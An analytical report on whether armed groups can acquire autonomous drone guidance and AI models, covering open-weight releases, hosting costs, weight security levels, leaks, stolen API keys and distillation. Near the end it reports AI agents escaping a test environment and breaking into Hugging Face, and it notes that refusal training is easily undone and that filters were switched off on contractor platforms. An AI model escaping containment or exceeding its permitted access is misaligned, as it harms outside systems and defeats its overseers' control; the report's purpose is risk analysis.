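Islamic State tried to buy autonomous technology as early as 2015. Conflict Armament Research found that a weapons designer in the group had set up a British front company, which signed contracts with suppliers in North America and Asia for image-recognition software, high-quality cameras and motorised mounts. The stated purpose in one contract was to detect flying objects "such as weather balloons". The company later added a second purpose, monitoring crop-spraying over farmland.

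The design called for several cameras on moving mounts. When the system spotted something in the air, all the cameras were supposed to turn towards it, lock on and track it. CAR noted that the mounts were heavy-duty and could perhaps have carried weapons. It concluded that the group may have wanted to build an automated anti-aircraft system around the tracker.

CAR found signed contracts and at least one payment for hardware, but no evidence that anyone completed the system. The link to weapons is an inference from the design and the buyer, so this evidence does not show that Islamic State built an autonomous weapon.

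The project was still ambitious. If the group had connected the tracker to a gun, software would have found the target without a person pointing it out. That would have been an easy kind of target selection, because Islamic State had no air force and its software would hardly have needed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

The project depended on outside specialists, and some of them became suspicious and withdrew, which acted as a form of control. Much of what the group had to commission in 2015 is now available as free software, without a contract.

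### Routes to more autonomy

**Features in consumer drones.** Many camera drones can hold their position, fly between set points and keep a cyclist or a car in the frame. The manufacturer controls these functions through the software it installs. Investigators have traced consumer drones from Islamic State back to distributors, so armed groups have certainly owned aircraft with some automatic functions. Any estimate of how often fighters use these functions in attacks is conjecture, because videos of drones dropping bombs rarely show which mode the pilot selected. The functions are designed for filming, so keeping a car in the frame helps with surveillance but doesn't steer the drone into the car.

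**Add-on guidance units** combine a camera with a small computer that does the image recognition. Some sellers offer drones with this guidance already fitted. In March 2026 Australia's ABC found one-way attack drones on a large Chinese online marketplace under civilian descriptions. In their catalogues, the suppliers promised AI guidance that could lock on to people, buildings and vehicles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Concerns raised over Shahed kamikaze drone listings on Alibaba*. The marketplace, which bans military weapons, removed the listings and suspended the sellers. The Jerusalem Post then found similar drones still for sale. In June DroneXL (2026) reported that another consumer site listed an AI-guided drone built to bring down other aircraft.

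These adverts are poor evidence of what a buyer would receive. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the sellers might never have shipped the drones, and that online marketplaces attract fraud. DroneXL noted that the interceptor's performance figures came from marketing copy, and that the manufacturer warned the delivered product might differ. Nobody has publicly linked any of the listings to an armed group. A test purchase would show whether the guidance works, and a unit recovered in the field would show that a group had bought it.

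The computers are better documented, though in Russian weapons. Ukrainian officials found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia, on a circuit board marked "Made in China". ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence found another in a new Russian missile. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, markings on the processor in that missile showed it was packaged as recently as October 2025. The missile was therefore recovered about ten months at most after the processor was packaged.

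A processor in the wreckage proves that the weapon could run an image-recognition model but not what the model was doing, so the claim that the Zaporizhzhia drone chose its own target rests mainly on the experts' reading of the attack. The published accounts also don't identify who bought the computers. Nvidia told Yildirim that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale. They are not sold in Russia, but resellers could have supplied them.

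American export rules restrict the large chips used in data centres but mostly leave out low-power computers of this type. China announced in 2024 that it would control exports of infrared imaging equipment, lasers that mark targets and high-precision motion sensors (Fortune, 2024). An armed group could plausibly buy the same computers through the resale trade that apparently served Russia, though Russia is much better funded. No published trace has yet shown an armed group doing so.

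Hobbyists and researchers have published free autopilot programs that fly an aircraft along a route and free image-recognition programs that pick out objects in video. Ukrainian engineers use such tools to speed up development and keep costs low, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. The software's developers can change or withdraw future versions, but they can't recall the copies people already have.

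A copied program has no serial number, so tracing it is nearly impossible unless an investigator can read the memory of a recovered drone. There is indirect evidence that armed groups use free autopilots. Workshops in several countries build their own aircraft, and customs officers have seized flight controllers, the small circuit boards that run an autopilot, on their way to the Houthis. Some of these boards probably run free software. The idea that armed groups have also fitted free image-recognition software to weapons is conjecture. Ukraine's engineers had factories, test ranges and a constant supply of combat footage, all of which a desert workshop lacks.

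**Captured or state-supplied systems.** The sponsor government controls this route, the only one that has clearly moved an armed group up the scale. The Houthis received Iranian weapons technology for years before they could strike at long range. A sponsor that improves the guidance on its own drones can pass it on in the same way.

Iran may have had drones that recognise targets by camera, and could have offered them to the Houthis. UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* describes a Shahed recovered in Ukraine with a module for this. A military-affiliated Telegram channel studied photographs of the wreckage and concluded that the drone was Iranian-made, not a Russian copy. But a single channel's reading of photographs is weak evidence, and nothing in the report connects the module to Yemen.

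Armed groups would gain less autonomy from captured equipment. The control station that rebels briefly held at Kidal was for flying drones by hand. A captured drone with its own guidance would be more useful if the owner had not locked or erased its software, but the captors would have to copy that software to get more than one flight.

### The model travels with the drone

Target following and target selection rely on a small onboard AI model. It does one narrow job, such as finding vehicles in video, and has to do it many times a second without an internet connection. The large general-purpose models behind chatbots do different work and usually need much bigger computers.

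Tracing a drone or guidance unit also traces the onboard model that came with it, but if someone copies only the model file, there is no hardware to trace. As with larger models, copying the file counts as diversion only if its owner had not made it publicly available.

Models trained on combat footage are the most valuable to steal. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models to make drones more autonomous, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). A copy could leak from any partner that holds the data or a model trained on it, though no such leak to an armed group has come to light. A stolen model that learned to find armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields may also do badly at finding pick-up trucks in the Sahara.

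Hardware is especially important in prevention because a group that has the model file still needs a computer to run it in flight, and that computer has a manufacturer, a production date and often a serial number. Field teams that record the processors in recovered drones would learn about the spread of onboard AI much sooner than anyone searching for the files.

### Will piloted drones be enough?

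Some observers expect AI-guided drones to reach armed groups quickly. Ynet's *‘IKEA’ missile market fears grow as Iran-style AI-guided attack drones surface* describes attack drones with AI navigation on sale for $2,000 to $5,000, and warns that groups such as Hezbollah could gain capabilities that once belonged to national armies. It relies heavily on the same kind of online listings, which raise the same doubts about what a seller would deliver. The ABC found cruise-missile types advertised at close to $50,000.

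A better argument for rapid spread is that autonomy would help groups that are short of drones and pilots. CSIS reports that with autonomous navigation Ukrainian forces can often hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. If that held in the Sahel, 180 drones, about the number that the training for Gao is thought to have required, would be enough for at least 90 targets instead of about 20. Software that handles the last part of the flight could also cut the training hours a new pilot needs. Sahelian groups already pass skills to each other quickly, and software is easier to share.

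*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* assigns only moderate confidence to this path. It describes the evidence that drone technology moves from states to armed groups as strong, but the step from there to AI as "inferential". It adds that terrorist groups may care more about local aims than about causing the greatest possible harm, which would reduce the effect of better drones.

One argument that piloted drones will suffice for armed groups is that these drones meet little resistance, and a pilot whose signal gets through has little need for autonomy. Ukraine and Russia turned to autonomy because of jamming. By one estimate cited in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones in their war fail because the signal is jammed or the target is out of range. In the Sahel, Lyammouri and Milnes found that counter-drone equipment was used in only ten of 245 incidents.

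Where armies do jam drones, groups have found simpler answers than autonomy. In April 2026 two FLA drones reached an army position near Aguelhok despite reported jamming, and Lyammouri and Milnes suspect the drones used a fibre-optic cable or some other way of avoiding it. They expect groups to adapt in four ways as defences improve, none of which involves onboard AI. In Myanmar, where the army has improved its defences, the contest has moved to FPV drones, fibre-optic cables and thermal cameras, according to Richard Horsey's assessment in War on the Rocks, but people still pilot the drones.

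The record so far supports this second view, at least for groups without a sponsor. Islamic State's automated system came to nothing, while quadcopters bought in ordinary shops wounded people in Mosul every day. JNIM, the group behind most of the Sahel's drone attacks, has shown no new capability for more than a year.

Better jamming or cheaper guidance could lead armed groups to use more autonomy. They would probably adopt target following first, because they could buy it ready-made and a person would still choose what to hit. Automated target selection offers less to a group that already has someone watching through the camera, and its errors could hit the group's own fighters and supporters. It would appeal more to a group that wanted to launch more drones at once than it had pilots for, or that did not care whom it hit.

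## Which AI models can an armed group simply download?

When someone copies a model file, nothing goes missing from an inventory, as it would if they stole a rifle. Whoever has the file can make a thousand more copies for little more than the price of the disks, and the developer cannot recall them.

Field tracing also works badly on such a file because all copies of a published model are identical, whereas each rifle has its own serial number. If police found a copy on a captured laptop, they could compare it with the public file to identify the model and version, much as a lot number identifies a batch of cartridges. They could not tell from the file who had downloaded it, or when. They would probably learn more from the laptop's serial number and stored messages.

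When a developer releases a model openly, it authorises everyone to download the file. An armed group can therefore get the model without a corrupt officer or a false end-user certificate, and investigators have no point of diversion to find.

People can use an open-weight model without downloading it, because many companies run these models on their own computers and sell access. Outsiders' ability to see and stop that use depends on where the model runs.

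| How the group uses the model | Who could notice or stop it |
|---|---|
| Closed model, through its developer's service | The developer |
| Open model, through a company that hosts it | That company, for its own customers |
| Open model, on rented computers | The cloud company, which knows the account but not normally what the customer asks the model |
| Open model, on the group's own computers | Nobody, unless someone seizes the machines |

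### How far open models trail closed ones

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the company had put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

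A figure like this depends on the day it is measured. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a stronger open model appears. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026 in *Open-weight models*. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, was similar in general ability to a closed OpenAI model from December 2025. CAISI had earlier found a lag of about eight months for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's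 *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Government testers have paid most attention to hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results don't show how a model would do against a defended network.

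| Measured by | When | What | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, one model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models to them. K3.1 Pro's lag also varies by test. On a test of work at a computer's command line it scored 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for a leading closed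 model. On a test of rebuilding whole programs it scored 31.5 against 65.0, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The index that gives a 93-day lag averages over such differences.

The longest of these gaps is under a year, and the supply does not depend on one country. In October 2026, Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that without two new American releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. By December the United States had several strong open models. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, an armed group could still download a Chinese model stronger than any of the American ones.

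### What it costs to run one

An armed group can download Kimi K3 for free, but it would have to pay for the computers to run it. Moonshot released the model in July 2026 and later developed it into K3.1 Pro. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) puts the total at about 1.5 terabytes, including the working memory for a single user. The best gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 of them.

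The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, less than 4 per cent, for each piece of text it produces. This reduces computation but not memory use. The Chinese writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, compares the model to a hospital with 896 departments. Each patient visits only 16, but all 896 have to stay open because nobody knows which 16 the next patient will need.

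Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for a proper installation. 快刀青衣 estimated that these would cost more than $2.4 million and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary Chinese home can take from the grid. Eight of the newest chips are enough for a small installation, and Dugan puts their rent at about $38 an hour, or $27,800 for a month of continuous use. Kummer reports in *It's Time to Deploy* that, two days after the release, engineers at a small company paid $56.79 an hour for eight chips of another make.

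Moonshot's own service charged $15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for the text that K3 writes. A heavy user who gets 50 million tokens a month would pay at most $750, so renting the chips costs about 37 times as much. The newer K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million tokens. It has the same number of parameters and should need about the same hardware, so renting costs about 56 times as much as the service. At that price, the rented machine becomes cheaper only above roughly 2.8 billion tokens a month. Kummer's measurements also show that the saving depends on heavy use. Self-hosting cost about a fifth of the service's price per token when the chips were fully busy, but about 14 times more than the service at the company's real workload.

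An armed group rarely has enough work to keep such a machine busy. A hosted service would therefore be cheaper, but someone else can see the account, so a group would self-host only if it strongly wanted secrecy. A well-funded group could afford to self-host. The financial accounts that Danish police found for Islamic State's drone brigade listed more than $120,000 of purchases over about half a year, enough to rent eight chips for four months. A camp in northern Mali could hardly run the chips, but a supporter in a city could rent them remotely. That supporter would leave the cloud company an account and a payment record, which is more than the Dubai quadcopter buyers left.

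Smaller models need much less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a gaming computer can now run something comparable to the best closed models of late 2025. That would be enough for a group to translate a statement or draft a leaflet.

### What armed groups have done with AI models

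Propaganda is the best-documented use. By November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremist material online, had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist channels, both far-right and jihadist. In May 2024 *The Washington Post* described News Harvest, a series of video bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Islamic State supporters had started it after the group's attack on a concert hall near Moscow that March. Because supporters made the bulletins, they are weaker evidence of what the group's own media office does.

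Islamic State publishes propaganda for readers in many countries, so AI language tools are a natural fit for its work. Tech Against Terrorism documented a supporter who said he had used AI speech recognition to transcribe the group's Arabic recordings. It also reported that a pro-Islamic State technical support channel had published a guide to using generative AI securely. This advice is mainly useful for hosted services, where the provider can see who is using the model.

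The clearest records of people using AI for technical questions concern individuals with no armed group behind them. The American soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about explosives, and police published some of his questions. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The FBI said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. Neither case shows that the chatbot provided anything the man could not have found with a search engine.

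Most evidence on planning comes from tests by researchers. *Generating Terror* (2024), a study by Weimann and colleagues for the Combating Terrorism Center, put requests about recruitment, attack planning and other terrorist tasks to five hosted chatbots and got usable answers about half the time. The results show what chatbots would say in 2023, but not whether any group had asked them. Many official statements about terrorists and AI likewise describe what groups could do rather than what they have done.

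These cases date from 2023 to 2025, and ordinary people's use of AI has grown greatly since, so armed groups presumably do more with it now. The evidence also overrepresents hosted models, because a provider can search its logs and give an account's history to the police, while a model on a fighter's own laptop leaves no such history outside the laptop. It is seldom possible to tell from a finished picture or video which tool made it, and some of the image generators in wide use by 2023 were open-weight. Better evidence will most likely come from police work on seized devices, since a model file is easy to recognise by its size and contents.

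### The argument over open release

Supporters of open release first point to the control it gives users. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, without sending data to its developer, and adapt it to a particular job. Nobody can withdraw it or change it without the user's knowledge. AISI also lists these benefits, and adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights.

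Another argument for open models is competition. 快刀青衣 reported that K3 cost about $15 per million tokens when closed models of similar ability cost around $50, and attributed the difference to open models. In July 2026 more than 20 companies and institutions, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a public letter defending open models. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic had not signed by 28 July. Some signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI is good for hardware.

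Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called that overstated and said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

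The main objection to open release is that it is permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. According to AISI, a developer loses all of these options once the weights are public. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and people with the weights can often undo it easily. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests. It treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because the tests cover only what a person can get by asking, without changing the weights.

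Developers can still strengthen a model's safeguards or limit its training before they publish it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Moonshot removed security-related material from part of K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, the score on the company's own test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw, fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. The model therefore kept most of this ability.

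AISI does not call for an end to open release. It treats the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the closed model. This makes sense for software, where a patch can protect millions of machines, but it helps much less against an insurgency. A village in central Mali needs jamming equipment and soldiers to protect it from a quadcopter, and their arrival does not depend on when a model comes out.

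### What a model adds

Both camps can agree that a model matters only if it lets someone do more harm than they could without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a test of this marginal risk. An analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then examines the evidence for any added risk, estimates how easily defences could adjust to it, and states the assumptions made. The test compares open models with both closed models and older tools such as search engines.

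In an experiment published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, small teams role-played planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. The models dated from 2023 and were far weaker than those anyone can download today, so the result is now weak evidence about the risk. The design is still useful because it measures how much a model helps, not just whether it answers questions.

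Nobody has run such a trial on insurgents, but the test can be applied roughly to a group like JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel. AI probably saves such a group a lot of labour on propaganda and translation. But free hosted services and last year's open models already do this work well, so each new open release adds close to nothing, and withholding the newest weights would not stop the group from using AI this way.

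A model could also answer a fighter's questions about drones in his own language at any hour. But he already has videos and possibly an ally who will send a trainer. A chatbot can't supply drones or replace the hundreds of hours of practice that a skilled pilot needs.

A strong open model might help an armed group most with software. Free image-recognition programs are already available, but a group without engineers can do little with them. K3.1 Pro came within a point of a leading closed model on the command-line test, which covers some of an engineer's work. The group would still need hardware, test flights and suitable images. No published case shows a group using a model this way, but it is reasonable to watch for one.

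The strongest measured evidence that AI models add to their users' abilities comes from hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This ability matters more to a criminal group that steals money online than to an insurgent group fighting for villages. A cartel or militia with a few technically skilled members might fall in between.

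If a hosted closed model would answer a request, an open model adds only privacy. It offers more when the hosted service would refuse or report the request. Such requests cover a small part of an insurgent group's work, but they include the most dangerous part.

When developers apply the marginal-risk test to one release at a time, every model can pass because each adds little to the one before, even though the whole series adds a great deal. K3.1 Pro is a small advance on K3 but a very large one on what a group could download in 2023. An analyst studying how open models have changed an armed group's abilities needs the older baseline, while the recent one is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish next month.

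## Could an armed group steal or be given a closed model?

An armed group could get a closed model's weights if intruders copied them from the developer's computers, an employee leaked them, a business partner lost them, or a government with a copy passed them on. No public record shows an armed group getting a leading closed model by any of these routes. Restricted weights have leaked at least twice, though, and both times the source seems to have been someone the developer had given access to them.

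### How far the comparison with weapons goes

The ways in which weapons leave lawful hands have rough equivalents for model weights.

| Weapons | Weights | Publicly known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from a poorly guarded store | Intruders copy the file from the developer | None for a leading closed model |
| Corrupt sale by a soldier or official | An employee leaks or sells the file | None for a leading closed model |
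| Retransfer by an approved buyer | A customer, researcher or cloud company passes the file on or loses it | LLaMA (2023), Mistral (2024) |
| Deliberate supply by a government | A state passes on a copy that it holds or has stolen | None |
| Capture in battle | Fighters seize a machine that holds the file | None for a large model |

The comparison between a developer and an army works best for storage. Both hold something valuable that only some people are allowed to handle, and the weakest security may be a partner's rather than their own.

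Weapons theft is a poor comparison for model theft in terms of quantity. The 124 cases of poor stockpile security that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) traced involved only 125 weapons, so each theft armed very few people. One stolen model file could supply every group that has the computers to run it. Stopping 99 thefts out of 100 therefore protects a rifle stockpile well, but does little to contain a model if the hundredth thief publishes the weights.

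Model weights also lose their value faster than weapons do. Most of the weapons that CAR could date were more than 20 years old and still in use. Open-weight models have been matching closed ones within months, so an armed group that can wait has little reason to steal a closed model when it could soon download a similar one for free.

Battlefield capture is the most common source in CAR's traced cases, but it hardly applies to closed models because developers keep large models in data centres far from any front. That could change if armies install such models at their own headquarters.

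### The leaks of 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a copy that anyone could download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

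Both cases resemble a buyer passing on weapons in breach of its end-user certificate, and neither involved a known break-in. Meta had approved many recipients and could not control what each did with the file, so LLaMA was never as closely held as the models companies now keep on their own servers. Mensch said the Mistral copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the file. A developer that marks each customer's copy differently can find out whose copy leaked, much as an import mark ties a rifle to one army, but can't get the file back.

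### RAND's five levels

AI companies take much of their vocabulary for protecting weights from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 "attack vectors", meaning methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, ranging from ordinary hacking and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins.

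The researchers then divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and used the experts' opinions to score how feasible each method was for each class. They defined five security levels, each meant to withstand the corresponding class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Leading developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks with no particular target | Reached |
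| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Probably reached |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Roughly here, with gaps on insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A few measures in place |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Not reached |

SL3 is therefore the level meant to stop armed groups and criminal syndicates. RAND grouped them with disloyal employees because defending against each costs about the same, though some of the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

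Only eight of the 38 methods were within reach of states but not of criminal syndicates or weaker attackers. This does not show that a syndicate could probably steal a leading developer's model, because the scores are based on a victim with the security of an average technology company, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker any closer to the weights. A thief would need several such steps in a row and would then have to get a very large file out unnoticed.

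The levels are also guidance, and RAND warned that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Placing a company at SL3 is a judgement, usually based on the company's own description of its defences.

### What level have developers reached?

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it secures its model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began applying stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, and aimed the security measures at thieves who do not work for a state. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described protection against "most non-state attackers", including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. An earlier version of its policy listed terrorist organisations among the attackers it meant to stop.

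Anthropic's February report excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to leak the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so Anthropic's own description falls short of SL3 on this point.

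Anthropic lists ten notable controls. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, so one corrupt or blackmailed person can't get them alone. The company also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. For example, the weights of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would take almost 13 days to copy over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second. Theft would still be possible, but defenders would have days to notice it.

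Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version of its August 2026 report, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said in its own report that no leading developer, itself included, could yet withstand state attackers with the most advanced hacking tools.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, places leading AI companies at roughly SL3. According to the essay, Anthropic already uses at least one SL4 measure, allowing only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices, and OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them. The estimate agrees with Anthropic's claims but does not independently confirm them, because it rests partly on the same company documents. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a proposed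 standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

Cloud companies may be a weak point. Developers run their models in data centres belonging to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also compete with them. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic promised protection against corporate spies but cannot provide it against spies at the companies that host its models. The essay is not evidence that anyone at a cloud company has tried to steal model weights. If the argument is right, a sympathiser at a cloud company could help an armed group without working for an AI developer.

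It is harder to stop employees from leaking the techniques behind AI models than the weights. Experts RAND consulted about protecting these techniques rated human routes, such as recruitment and careless talk, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while techniques sit in many people's heads and documents. Employees can also describe a training method in conversation, whereas a trillion weights are too many to memorize. Stolen techniques would be useless to an armed group, though, because it would still have to train a model.

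Anthropic has since set a more ambitious aim in its 2026 policy, which recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive and names RAND's SL4 as the goal, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This is a recommendation, and the August report shows that security is still far from that level.

### What intruders have taken since 2023

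The recorded intrusions at closed-model developers have exposed information, computer code and access to models. None of the published accounts reports stolen weights.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed details of Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, and then the source code of its coding tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes both Anthropic leaks as company mistakes, so no break-in was needed to expose the information.

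The most serious case came in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach model weights or customer data. Jungco (2026) probably described the same case in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* on 22 April, when Anthropic was still investigating.

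Both cases began with a business partner, since the contractors worked for suppliers and the person Mistral blamed for its leak worked for a customer. The Mistral leaker had a copy of the file, but Anthropic had kept its weights on its own systems, so the contractors had only access that the company could cancel. Anthropic's breach therefore ended when the company found out.

O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. This was a failure of containment, not a theft of weights by outsiders.

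This record is probably incomplete. Security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public, and an intelligence service that had copied a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The lack of public reports is better evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model, because many of them make money by threatening to publish what they steal, and no group has publicly threatened to publish a leading model's weights.

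### Using a closed model without holding it

An armed group can get answers from a closed model without having its weights. It can open an account under a false name, borrow a sympathiser's account, or use someone else's.

Criminals already use stolen API keys to access closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists, probably affiliated with a collective called ShinyHunters, who stole companies' API keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist also used stolen keys to attack several victims. The key's owner pays for the thief's usage, and the thief's requests at first look like they come from a legitimate customer.

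However, the developer still sees the requests and can close the account, as Anthropic did in the cases it described. Those are only the cases it caught, so they don't show how many it missed. Among people misusing Claude for hacking, the share Anthropic rated as medium or high risk rose from 33 to 56 per cent in less than a year. This could be because criminals are getting more dangerous or because the company is getting better at spotting the dangerous ones.

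*Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) lists Yemen, China, Russia and Iran among the countries linked to the misuse cases. The link to Yemen may not involve the Houthis, who control only part of the country, but it suggests that people in a war zone can use a closed model without stealing it.

Safeguards can fail on hosted models too. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons questions, which applied to ordinary subscribers, did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the companies that hired them had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording suspicious requests. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had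 kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model to imitate a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the new model on the replies. RAND counts distillation among the 38 ways of obtaining a model's weights, although the copier never gets the original file, only a new model that imitates some of the original's abilities.

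*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the model trained on them gets measurably better at coding, hacking or biology tasks that Anthropic considers high-risk. To make copying harder, Anthropic shortens and rewrites the reasoning that Claude shows between its steps, since this text is especially useful for training. In Anthropic's tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

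An armed group has little use for distillation. It would need a good model to start from, engineers and a lot of computing power, and the result would be weaker than the original. AI companies are much better placed to do it. Constantin reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anthropic competes with both, so its accusation warrants some caution.

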